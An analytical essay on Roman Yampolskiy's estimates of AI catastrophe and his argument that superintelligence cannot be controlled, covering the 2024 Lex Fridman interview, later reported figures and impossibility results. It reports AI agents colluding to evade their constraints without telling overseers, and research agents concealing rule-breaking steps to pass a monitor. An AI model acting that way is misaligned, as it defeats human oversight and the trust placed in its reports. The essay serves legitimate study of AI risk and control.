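# Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) and the 2024 Lex Fridman interview

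## What was said in the June 2024 interview

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people will never be able to keep control of an AI system much more intelligent than they are. On 2 June 2024, Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcaster, released an interview with him lasting two and a quarter hours. Three days later, Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* (2024) gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction as 99.9 percent, a figure that has been associated with him since. However, he gives no such estimate in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where the closest statement to it comes from Fridman.

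### Yampolskiy and the vocabulary of doom

Yampolskiy came to the subject through computer security. His 2008 doctorate from the University at Buffalo dealt with intrusion detection. He wrote algorithms to catch the bots that were then a nuisance to online casinos, and he told his university's news service that it struck him the bots would only get better (UofL News, *Q&A*, 2024). At Louisville he founded the Cyber Security Lab, and his faculty page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, still lists digital forensics and behavioral biometrics beside AI safety among his interests. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit focused on existential risks, credits him on its *Advisory Board* page with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. CRC Press released his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*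 on 23 February 2024, a little over three months before the interview. It has a chapter on each problem named in its title, and others on unverifiability, accidents and the arguments of skeptics. Fridman introduced him as the book's author, and much of the conversation follows its chapters.

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among online rationalists and AI researchers and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. By October 2026, Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). People who quote these numbers often mean different events. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. They also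 use different time frames and conditions. Some assume that somebody builds a superintelligent machine, while others factor in the chance that nobody does. Drawing on the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, Harford says a prediction needs an objective measure of the outcome and a deadline before anyone can hold its maker to account.

About twenty minutes into the conversation, Yampolskiy defined two of the other terms. He described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform in any domain in which a human can, and superintelligence as a system superior to all humans in all domains. Narrow AI, by contrast, is a system that engineers build for one kind of task, such as predicting how proteins fold. He complained that people had begun to say AGI when they meant superintelligence. The distinction matters for his own claim because he also thought that the language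 models of 2024, averaged over common human tasks, were already smarter than an average person, so on one reading AGI had arrived. He fears systems more capable than that, although he too says "AGI or superintelligence" when discussing control.

### The opening exchange

The episode begins with a short clip of Yampolskiy, followed by Fridman's recorded introduction. Fridman says Yampolskiy argues that there is an "almost 100% chance that AGI will eventually destroy human civilization." He then says the engineers he talks to put p(doom), which he defines as the probability of AGI killing all humans, at around one to 20 percent, while others put it at 70, 80 or 90 percent and Yampolskiy at "99.99 and many more nines percent". He gives no source for Yampolskiy's figure. Fridman has now described two different outcomes, the end of civilization and the death of every human being, without giving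 a date for either.

The conversation proper opens at 00:02:20 in the transcript. Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilization. Yampolskiy asks, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman offers a hundred years. So the timeframe that later appeared in accounts of Yampolskiy's estimate came from Fridman.

Yampolskiy then answers at some length without giving a number. He says that controlling AGI or superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do a good job with the next few GPT models, he says, but the systems keep improving, begin to modify themselves and interact with malicious people. Someone whose credit card is copied gets a new one, but with an existential risk "you only get one chance". He ends by saying that Fridman is really asking how likely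 it is that people will create the most complex software ever with zero bugs on the first try, and that it will stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Fridman does not press him for a percentage and moves on to whether gradual progress would help.

Listeners will fill in the blank with "almost no chance", as Yampolskiy surely intended. But that is the probability of flawless software, and it implies a near-certain p(doom) only if some bug during the century is enough to bring civilization down. Fridman raised this objection two minutes later, calling it "a big leap" from a system doing something its makers did not intend to its destroying human civilization. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportionate to capability. Today's systems fail and cause the limited harm they can, and a system able to affect all of humanity would fail on that scale. His answer describes the most damage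 a failure could do, but he gave no estimate of how often failures would come close to that maximum.

He does say "99.9" once, more than an hour later, at 01:09:25, but he is referring to the assurance of safety that a good verification effort might provide, not the probability of doom. Verification means proving or checking that a system does what its specification requires. Fridman asks where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper whose contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, falls short. Yampolskiy recalls that he also proposed formal proofs of safety in his early papers, and that he later came to think they would not suffice. "We can get 99.9," he says, and closer with exponentially more resources, "but we never get to a hundred percent." He thinks 99.9 is too little for a system that makes a billion decisions a second and stays in use for a century.

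The only near-certainty Yampolskiy expressed as a probability was that we live in a simulation. When Fridman asked how probable that is, he replied, "I know never to say 100%, but pretty close to that."

This account relies on a human-typed transcript that carries a warning of possible errors. At one point it has Yampolskiy wanting "mar AI systems" for jobs like protein folding, where he must have said "narrow". A similar error could garble a figure, so the recording settles any dispute over a single word. But a transcription error is unlikely to have removed a percentage from the opening exchange while leaving the surrounding sentences intact. Times on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode page run about seven minutes later than those in the transcript because the audio edition includes advertisements.

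Fridman's introduction still does not distort Yampolskiy's view, since nothing Yampolskiy says in the two hours contradicts a very high p(doom). He grants that humans can keep up with the machines' attacks "for a while", but says they cannot do so indefinitely because the gap in intelligence eventually grows too large. However, the wording of the estimate in this episode is Fridman's, not Yampolskiy's.

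### What counts as doom

The outcome was even less settled than the deadline, which was improvised in the opening exchange. About five minutes in, Fridman suggested that most of the bad futures would not involve mass death. People might live like animals in a zoo, or drugged and content as in *Brave New World*. He asked whether Yampolskiy had those futures or literal extinction in mind. "I think about a lot of things," Yampolskiy said, and went through them.

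Yampolskiy defined X-risk, or existential risk, as a future in which everyone is dead, and S-risk, or suffering risk, as one in which everyone wishes they were dead. When pressed for an example, he described somebody malevolent who wants to torture all of humanity for as long as possible, in a world where medicine has solved aging and death no longer ends the torture. Fridman doubted that anyone in history had set out to maximize suffering, rather than causing it in the belief that they were doing good. Yampolskiy pointed to people without empathy, and to school shooters who he thought would kill millions if their weapons allowed it.

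The "i" in i-risk stands for *ikigai*, a Japanese word Yampolskiy uses for paid work that a person is good at and society needs. In this scenario, machines do all the jobs and people lose the meaning they got from work. "We're not losing 10% of jobs. We're losing all jobs," he said, and he said this would happen within a single generation. To the three lettered risks he added Fridman's zoo scenario, in which humans are safe and alive but decide nothing. Seven weeks later, he told UofL News that suffering is somewhat worse than extinction and that the loss of meaning is the best of the three.

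Doom in this sense includes much more than extinction, and Yampolskiy never says how he would divide the total among the possible outcomes. A 99.9 percent chance that at least one of these futures comes about is compatible with a 90 percent chance of extinction or a 10 percent chance. Saying that he puts human extinction at 99.9 percent therefore attributes to him a claim he did not make here and may not believe.

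The line between the mildest bad outcome and a good one is also blurred. Fridman objected that people still enjoy chess although computers play it far better, and that people without jobs might fill their days with games. Yampolskiy called this "an option" and mentioned his own proposal of personal universes, in which each person gets a virtual world to arrange as they please while "someone else takes care of your needs". Near the end of the interview, he named life in such a universe as one way his fears could turn out to be mistaken. From outside, that life looks rather like the zoo. For him, the difference seems to be whether the system that runs the worlds is aligned with the people in them, a problem his proposal doesn't solve.

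### What he would do, and how he might be wrong

In his own words, Yampolskiy makes a conditional claim: "If we create general superintelligences, I don't see a good outcome long-term." His remedy is not to create them, and he continues, "The only way to win this game is not to play it." Fridman had asked what will happen in the next hundred years, which also depends on whether anybody builds such a machine in that time.

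Yampolskiy wants people to build narrow AI but not superintelligence. "I love AI, I love technology," he told Fridman, and he thinks narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits people hope for. He expects them even to cure aging, just as one made progress on protein folding without being able to play chess. He compared the idea to the separation of powers, in which a state divides authority among courts, legislature and executive because anyone who holds all of it is dangerous.

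For general systems he proposed a pause, and he tied its length to a condition in place of a date. Development should stop until its makers can do certain things, which he described as a toolbox:

- explain everything about a system's design and workings
- predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal
- control it, whether by direct command or in some hybrid or advisory arrangement
- verify it
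- communicate with it without ambiguity

If these turn out to be possible, the developers may go ahead. If he is right that they are impossible, the pause "becomes a permanent ban". UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), a university profile published sixteen months later, reports that he made the same proposal.

This is a very high standard. Yampolskiy cites car makers and drug companies as the model because they must show that a product is safe before they sell it. But by his own account, regulators ask them for appropriate safety studies, which is much less than an explanation of everything. He would reply that nobody can recall this kind of AI after it fails. The pause is therefore in effect a ban unless partial explanation and prediction could ever be good enough, and he thinks they could not.

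Yampolskiy doubts that people will heed him. He argued that a pause in one country leaves others free to continue, and that once training a dangerous model takes only a desktop computer, "any kid in the garage" can do it. He called much of the regulation on offer "security theater", but he supports it because red tape slows companies down and moves their money from computing to lawyers. This pessimism makes his conditional claim more similar to an answer to Fridman's question, because someone who expects people to build superintelligence regardless will give nearly the same answer to both.

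Yampolskiy's case for stopping does not depend on a p(doom) near 100 percent, and someone whose p(doom) is 10 percent could accept it. When Fridman argued that present systems were a long way from agents with wills of their own, Yampolskiy conceded that Fridman might be completely right and asked what probability he would put on it. Even a 10 percent chance of error, Yampolskiy said, would mean betting all of humanity.

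Toward the end, Fridman asked what gave him hope. "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before," Yampolskiy answered. Fridman then asked him to imagine looking back from a hundred years ahead and explain why he had been wrong. Yampolskiy first suggested a catastrophe that prevents the development of advanced microchips. Besides the personal universes, he mentioned that somebody might find a way to build AI without neural networks, which are hard to scrutinize, and that aliens might give us a friendly superintelligence. He had brought up aliens an hour earlier to illustrate that verification is circular, because checking a new system requires an equally complex one that has already been proved safe. Aliens could supply the first such system.

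Most of these would make the prediction wrong without showing a flaw in the argument. If a disaster stopped chip production, for example, nobody would build superintelligence or find out whether people could have controlled it. Only the new kind of AI would show a mistake in his reasoning about control, and he immediately added that he could not see how it would work, because his objections are general and not tied to a particular design. He was more willing to compromise on numbers. He would accept decades instead of years, and a superintelligence five times smarter than humans instead of a million times, though he thought five times would still be enough to dominate.

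Yampolskiy ended the interview by telling Fridman that "my dream is to be proven wrong", ideally by readers of his papers or book who show where he went wrong. He answered "I'm wrong!" when UofL News asked him in July for the best-case scenario.

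## His statements before and after the interview

By his own account, Yampolskiy took up AI safety expecting to help solve the control problem, which is how to keep an AI system more capable than its makers under human direction. Over most of the 2010s, he came to think that nobody can solve it. That change is much easier to document than any change in his p(doom), which reporters and interviewers have put at 99 to 99.999999 percent, with no consistent trend over time.

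### From engineering to impossibility

In his early papers, Yampolskiy treats safety as an engineering problem and proposes formal proofs. *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) proposes a protocol for confinement, or "boxing", in which researchers isolate a dangerous AI system from the outside world while they study it, much as they would a computer virus.

He now says that boxing only buys time. In *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification podcast that Nate Hagens recorded on 1 September 2026, he said that AI companies were doing basically what he and his colleagues had first suggested, and that this makes a system "safer, not safe". Somebody has to look at the system's output, and a clever enough system can use it to manipulate them. He added that the early work had already described confinement as a short-term measure. If so, he already doubted in 2012 that confinement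 would be enough, though he was still optimistic about AI safety as a whole.

He told Hagens that his change of mind took "almost a decade", which roughly fits the dates. In Speak's *#2345*, an automatic transcript of his 2025 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he says he started around 2012 with the aim of solving the problem for humanity. His 2020 paper *On Controllability of AI* argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In March 2021 he told Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, that he had begun "with a lot of belief that it can be done", but had found that each component of a possible solution was either known to be impossible or very likely impossible in practice. He mentioned no single discovery that changed his mind. In 2026 he attributed his old view to hubris and said he didn't know why the answer had not been obvious.

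Yampolskiy's claim was a little softer in 2021 than it is now. He called a full solution "very unlikely". When Greenberg wondered how anyone could rule out superintelligence within 20 years, Yampolskiy answered that 20 years is very little time for research this difficult, and that safety researchers would probably need at least that long "to even have a chance". In Triggernometry (2026), an April interview with Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, he said that anyone who promised to solve the problem given a million dollars and more time was lying. The contrast suggests that he kept getting more certain after 2020, but it is limited evidence because in 2021 he was partly going along with Greenberg's hypotheticals.

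He says he is confident partly because nobody has refuted him. He told Rogan that he had challenged other researchers to publish a proof or a patent showing that the problem is solvable, and he told Kisin and Foster that researchers had had a decade to do it. But he also told Rogan that when he says no software is guaranteed to be safe, people usually reply that of course it isn't and everyone knows that. These people accept his premise and carry on anyway, perhaps because they doubt that safety has to be perfect. If so, they have no reason to write the rebuttal he is waiting for.

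### The first percentage

Yampolskiy did not give Greenberg a p(doom) in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed him twice in the next three years. The episode page for the first interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023), lists impossibility results and how much risk to accept among its topics. The page for the second, *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024), lists a segment on evidence that AI can't be controlled. Neither page gives a percentage. He may have given one in conversation or on X, but no figure from before March 2024 has been found.

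The earliest figure, 99.999999 percent, is also the highest. That month Elon Musk told a seminar at the Abundance Summit that he put the chance of AI ending humanity at "about 10% or 20%" and thought the good scenario more probable. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that Musk was "a bit too conservative". He could not see why Musk wanted to pursue the technology at all, since he considered an uncontrolled superintelligence equally bad whoever builds it. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which took these quotations from Business Insider, gives Yampolskiy's own estimate outside quotation marks, so his exact words are uncertain here too.

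Taken literally, 99.999999 percent leaves humanity one chance in 100 million of avoiding doom, while the 99.9 percent that Business Insider printed in June leaves one in a thousand. Yampolskiy's estimate of that chance would have risen 100,000-fold in about ten weeks, but nothing he said to Fridman suggests such a change.

### The figures since June 2024

Interviewers and reporters have supplied nearly all the later numbers. Joe Rogan gave one in *#2345* of The Joe Rogan Experience (2025), and Geoff Nielson, who hosts the podcast Digital Disruption for the research firm Info-Tech, gave another in *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All* (2025). Others appeared in a line in Scribner and in the headline *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* on VladTV, a site that covers hip-hop and celebrity news.

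| Date | Occasion | Figure | Who stated it | Outcome and time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2021 | Clearer Thinking | None | – | Whether people can control superintelligence; no time frame |
| March 2024 | TechRadar, on his comments to Business Insider | 99.999999% | The reporter | AI wiping out humanity; no time frame |
| 2 June 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "99.99 and many more nines percent" | Lex Fridman, in his introduction | AGI killing all humans; no time frame |
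| 5 June 2024 | Business Insider | 99.9% | The reporter | Human extinction; a hundred years |
| 3 July 2025 | The Joe Rogan Experience | "like, 99.9" | Joe Rogan | Humanity dying; no time frame |
| 11 August 2025 | Digital Disruption | 99.99% | Geoff Nielson | An extinction-level event; a hundred years |
| 15 April 2026 | Triggernometry | 99%, "even as high as that" | Konstantin Kisin, for the sake of argument | Superintelligence killing everyone; no time frame |
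| 26 June 2026 | VladTV | 99.9% | The headline | AI wiping out humanity; no time frame |
| 1 September 2026 | The Great Simplification | "north of ninety-nine percent" | Nate Hagens | Human extinction; "eventually" |
| 9 September 2026 | Scribner | 99.99% | The reporter | "Doom", with the meaning left open; no time frame |

Yampolskiy's estimate has not steadily risen since March 2024, though people often describe it as rising. The number of nines in the reported figures runs eight, more than four, three, three, four, two, three, at least two, four. This isn't really a fall either, because the speakers were not all asking about the same event, and none of these sources quotes Yampolskiy stating the percentage himself. The impression of a rise may come from comparing the 99.9 percent of June 2024 with a later 99.99, or from his telling Nielson to "keep adding nines". His forecast of 99 percent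 unemployment by 2030 is a separate claim and does not belong in the series.

But he does not disown the figures. He told Rogan that the heads of AI companies had p(doom)s of around 30 percent, "not like mine", before Rogan had attributed any number to him. When Hagens said that listeners would have heard him put the odds of extinction above 99 percent, he did not dispute it and answered the rest of the question, about how to warn people without paralyzing them. So it seems fair to say that his p(doom) is above 99 percent, though the record does not support a more precise figure.

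### What he says the number means

When Rogan brought up the "99.9" figure, Yampolskiy said it is "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". Hagens later asked whether he had changed his odds recently, and Yampolskiy did not say yes or no. He said the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence, and compared it to the answer of zero that someone would give if asked for the odds of making a perpetual motion machine. He said the individual nines do not correspond to properties of any model.

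An estimate like Yampolskiy's should not change with the news, and he kept it the same in this interview, although an ordinary forecaster would have adjusted for some of the events he discussed. Hagens brought up a recent breakout by OpenAI agents that involved the AI company Hugging Face. By Yampolskiy's account, thousands of agents had worked together for four months to get around their constraints without telling the people in charge. He thought the episode confirmed what he had published in 2012. He also listed some good signs: the US government had banned a few models, the leaders of top labs had suggested they might be open to a pause, and perhaps 1,200 lab employees had signed a letter asking the government for the means to slow down.

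His timelines have changed somewhat more. In 2021 he told Greenberg only that superintelligence might be much less than 50 years away. In June 2024 he said he did not know when AGI would arrive, but cited prediction markets that pointed to 2026. By September 2026 he expected that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, could begin in 2027, and said he didn't know how long it would take from there. He knows such dates tend to slip, and joked to Rogan that everyone had thought AGI was two years away for the last five years. A shift of ten years either way hardly affects his p(doom), because that estimate covers a century.

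He explained the figure differently to Nielson, as the conclusion of a chain of assumptions. The first is that developers are on course to build AGI and, soon afterwards, superintelligence. The second is that nobody knows how to control it. When Nielson asked why the answer was not 100 percent, Yampolskiy said that he might have made a mistake in one of his arguments and that there was a "tiny chance" that people would have the sense to stop at advanced tools.

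That second reason belongs in the estimate only if the estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. In the explanation he gave Hagens, somebody has already built it. So he gave Nielson the probability of catastrophe, but the number he explained to Hagens is the probability of catastrophe given that superintelligence exists. He expects little restraint, so the two probabilities are close, as they were in the Fridman interview. Still, he doesn't consider the matter settled. When Kisin suggested accepting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone within ten years, he replied, "Let's not accept it."

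The second slippage is from loss of control to extinction. Yampolskiy told Hagens that once a superintelligence is out of control, it is only a matter of time before it "decides to do something with us". That need not mean killing everyone, as with the zoo he discussed with Fridman. When Kisin asked whether an AI might look after people as pets, Yampolskiy said this could happen and was one of the better outcomes, though owners sometimes neuter their pets or put them to sleep.

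### From a pause to a permanent ban

Yampolskiy's proposal has also become simpler. In June 2024 he wanted a pause that would end if developers met his conditions for safety. VladTV still described him as supporting a moratorium on certain kinds of superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist. Ten weeks later, he told Hagens, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." VladTV's description is a summary of a long interview, so he may have dropped the condition well before September.

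Little has changed for Yampolskiy, who never expected anyone to meet the conditions, but for everyone else, supporting a permanent ban depends much more on his impossibility claim than supporting a pause does. A person can support a pause because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Supporting a permanent ban is easier for those who believe that nobody ever will, or at least that the benefits could never justify the remaining risk.

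He would still allow narrow systems. He told Hagens that developers might keep them narrow by training a model only on the data for one problem and leaving a human to decide how to use the result. He had conceded to Nielson that the boundary between narrow and general systems is fuzzy. He said a sufficiently advanced narrow system may drift toward general abilities, or somebody may quickly repurpose it, though he thought a model trained only on chess was very unlikely to learn synthetic biology. A permanent ban would need a rule for the cases in between, and he did not offer such a rule in either interview.

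He told Hagens that any lab that stops alone loses its place to a competitor, so the United States and China would have to press all the leading labs to stop together. He thinks both governments have a selfish reason to do so, because neither an American president nor the Chinese Communist Party would stay in charge once somebody built a superintelligence. He told Kisin and Foster that he suspected China would hold back if the United States signaled that it was not entering an arms race, and that an agreement with China might be one of the easier parts.

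## Why he thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because he thinks people could not control a superintelligence however long they prepared. They would need what he calls a perpetual safety machine. On The Great Simplification he described this as a mechanism that never makes a mistake, no matter how far the AI improves itself, who attacks it or what it learns later. His argument that nobody can build one has four premises and a conclusion.

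### 1. People will build superintelligence, probably soon

In June 2024 Yampolskiy thought AI companies could reach AGI with more computing power and no new ideas. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had seen no diminishing returns from scale, and that people should ask how much AGI would cost instead of how long it would take. His rough estimate was a trillion dollars that year, a billion the next and a million within a few years. He saw no sign that the companies would hold back for safety.

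Fridman objected that companies were building tools. He argued that a tool can become very capable without making its own decisions, and he doubted that a company would want to go further, because it can't capture the value of a system it no longer controls. When Fridman said that GPT-4 did not have agency, Yampolskiy answered, "Not yet."

Events since then have favored Yampolskiy by weakening the objection that companies build only tools. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work as safety researchers. Each agent searched the literature, chose a method, wrote the code, trained a small model and used the score to plan its next attempt, for up to 48 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarizes the British government body's tests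 of more than 30 leading systems, describes AI as matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. The agents in the 2026 study still pursued a goal that people had given them, which falls short of the independent will Fridman had in mind.

### 2. No complex software is free of faults, and verification never reaches 100 percent

Yampolskiy applies this premise to every kind of checking. He told Fridman that peer review means two people approved a paper, and mathematicians have found errors in proofs others had relied on for hundreds of years. Testing is weaker still, because a test can reveal a lie but can't show that the system will never lie.

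Yampolskiy argued that anything used to verify an AI must itself be verified. No person can survey a network with trillions of connections, so developers have to check it with software. That software may also have faults, so another program or fallible people must check it, and so on without end. The system could verify itself, but Yampolskiy compared that to calling yourself the greatest guy in the world and offering your own word as proof. He concluded that an AI system is only as reliable as its verifiers.

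This regress can stop at a proof checker small enough for people to inspect, though some doubt about the hardware remains. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a huge AI system can search for a proof that a program meets its specification, and a small, fixed program can then check each step. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify small deterministic programs, and in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable.

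Yampolskiy's better argument is that even if a checker proves that the code matches the specification, somebody still has to write a specification that covers every way of harming people. If the specification is wrong, a flawless proof won't protect anyone. He told Fridman that nobody knows how to prove things about the physical world or about the states of the humans in it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that developers who use human preference data or written principles to guide a model during training move the problem into the specification without solving it.

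### 3. No single verification covers a system that keeps changing

Fridman read out a post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI is not a natural phenomenon and that people control its risks because they build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy replied that this was true of older systems, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Today's developers, he said, set some parameters, supply data and computing power, and let the model grow like a plant, then spend years finding out what it can do.

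Yampolskiy thinks even a thorough check of a trained model is no longer valid once the model keeps learning. The model may behave well during testing and differently later, as someone raised in a religious family may read new books and leave the faith. If it can rewrite its own code, it can also hide parts of that code outside the program that people inspect.

Developers could respond by verifying the system again after every change. Chen and colleagues did something like this on a small scale, though their agents were changing training methods, not themselves. A monitor had to approve an agent's code before it ran, and any edit cancelled the approval. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the code and served as the monitor, which is close to the circularity Yampolskiy describes. Chen and colleagues relied on the operating system instead of the monitor to protect the hidden benchmark from the agents.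 They found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had concealed a step that broke the rules so that their method would pass review, and the number that did so undetected is unknown.

Checking may also get harder as models improve. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the AI Security Institute used 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would work on more capable systems and how it could degrade.

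### What the impossibility results prove

Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics. Yampolskiy's closest equivalent to these laws is a collection of impossibility results, which are proofs or arguments that something cannot be done even in principle. He and Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, surveyed them in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which ACM Computing Surveys published in 2023. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the paper covers about 50 results that "may or may not be relevant" to AI safety.

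Many of the impossibility results that bear most directly on verification follow from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial property of behavior. For example, suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do harm. Take any program P that only does calculations, and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every P.

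However, the theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker could still approve some programs and return "don't know" for the rest, and a developer could run only the approved ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that verifying alignment is undecidable for systems able to run any program, but adds that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. The systems people most want to build may not be among them.

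Brcic and Yampolskiy also mark which results have proofs. Their marks are less favorable to him than the length of the list suggests:

| Result | What it says | Status according to Brcic and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability | There are fundamental limits on verifying proofs, software and the behavior of intelligent agents | Proved |
| Uncontainability | People cannot reliably stop a superintelligence from doing harm by recognizing its intent in advance | Proved |
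| Unpredictability | People cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter system, even if they know its goals | Proved, but not rigorously |
| Unexplainability | For some decisions, no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proved |
| Uncontrollability | Humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence | Proved, but not rigorously, and only under "degenerate conditions" |

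The title of his 2024 book includes the words "unexplainable", "unpredictable" and "uncontrollable". According to the survey, none of the three had a rigorous proof.

Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability is a paradox from his 2020 paper. If an AI that is supposed to follow every command literally is given the order "Disobey!", it has to disobey in order to obey, and if it refuses, it has disobeyed anyway, so nobody has complete control over it. No human employee could follow that order either, yet employers still direct their staff. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof also applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves.

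It also covers only what Yampolskiy calls explicit control. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under explicit control stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control it pulls over where it is safe, and under aligned control it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control the car doesn't wait for an order and may stop at a gym because the passenger could use a workout. Yampolskiy argues informally that the more an AI decides for people's own good, the less they control it, so no arrangement guarantees both safety and control. The survey leaves the status of the last three kinds to further research.

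It concludes that 100 percent guarantees of safety are unattainable but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". That is a much weaker claim than that nobody can control a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Yampolskiy quotes in the 2020 paper, distinguished between using "impossible" to mean a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy was aiming for a proof. He largely has one for perfect safety, but he has only the weaker kind of impossibility for safety that is merely very good.

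He would answer that very good is not enough. With existential risks, he wrote in 2020, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

### 4. Nobody can undo a failure at that level

Fridman accepted that extinction, unlike a stolen credit card, is final, but he questioned whether it would come without warning. He expected progress to be gradual, so dangers would appear early and on a small scale, and engineers and regulators would build defenses. He also pointed out that intelligent AI systems had not yet done any significant damage.

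Yampolskiy said small accidents work like vaccines. After an accident that killed 12 people, everybody would notice that they were still here and that smoking kills more, and research would continue. He also said a model might become dangerous two months into a nine-month training run, before anybody tested it. Testers, he argued, find only the abilities they think to look for, just as you could talk to a savant for hours without learning that he can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head.

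LeCun's second argument was that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks. Yampolskiy agreed that this had been right for tools, because a community of users finds the bugs, but he said that open-sourcing agents means handing weapons to psychopaths. LeCun had made a broader case in his own interview with Fridman. He expected many developers to build AI at once, so that good systems could fight rogue ones, and he compared safety to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the two men's arguments, using language models to extract each man's premises.

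Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute to three questions: whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance. They do not judge who is right, but their analysis shows that little of the dispute is about values, since both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

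The premise is true of extinction by definition, but it doesn't show how many failures of a very capable system would cause extinction before anybody could step in. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend keeping a human in the loop and an option to "undo", which would be pointless if every serious failure were final. By Yampolskiy's own account, people eventually detected the 2026 breakout by OpenAI agents that he cites as confirmation of his early work.

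The evidence on whether defenses are keeping up is mixed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

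Yampolskiy told Fridman that money widens the gap between AI capability and safety, because ten times the computing power gives a better model, but ten times the funding does not make a safety organization produce ten times the safety. Chen and colleagues' results count against this. Their AI agents significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, at about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

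Spending money can therefore make AI somewhat safer now. But the agents reduced these failures without eliminating them, mostly in small models, and people already knew how to measure them. Yampolskiy worries most about failures that nobody knows to test for. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because human judges could miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

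### 5. Given enough time, people lose control, with catastrophic results

Yampolskiy accepts that people can keep up with a superintelligence for a while, so his conclusion depends heavily on the length of time considered. If the chance of catastrophe each year is h, given that none has happened yet, the chance of one within a century is 1 − (1 − h)^100. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives about 9.5 percent, and a yearly risk of 1 percent gives about 63 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent requires a yearly risk of about 6.7 percent.

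Any constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain over an unlimited period, which is why Yampolskiy insists on the word "indefinitely". But the risk could fall over time. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would stay below 2 percent forever. Yudkowsky had this possibility in mind when he wrote that an impossibility proof would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because he thinks the gap in intelligence will keep growing and defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. He may be right, but this is a forecast that theorems about verification don't establish.

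His example of a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century gives another reason to distrust small error rates. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the system would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions. He did not say how 99.9 percent assurance would translate into errors, but if one decision in a thousand were wrong, the system would make about 3 × 10^15 errors.

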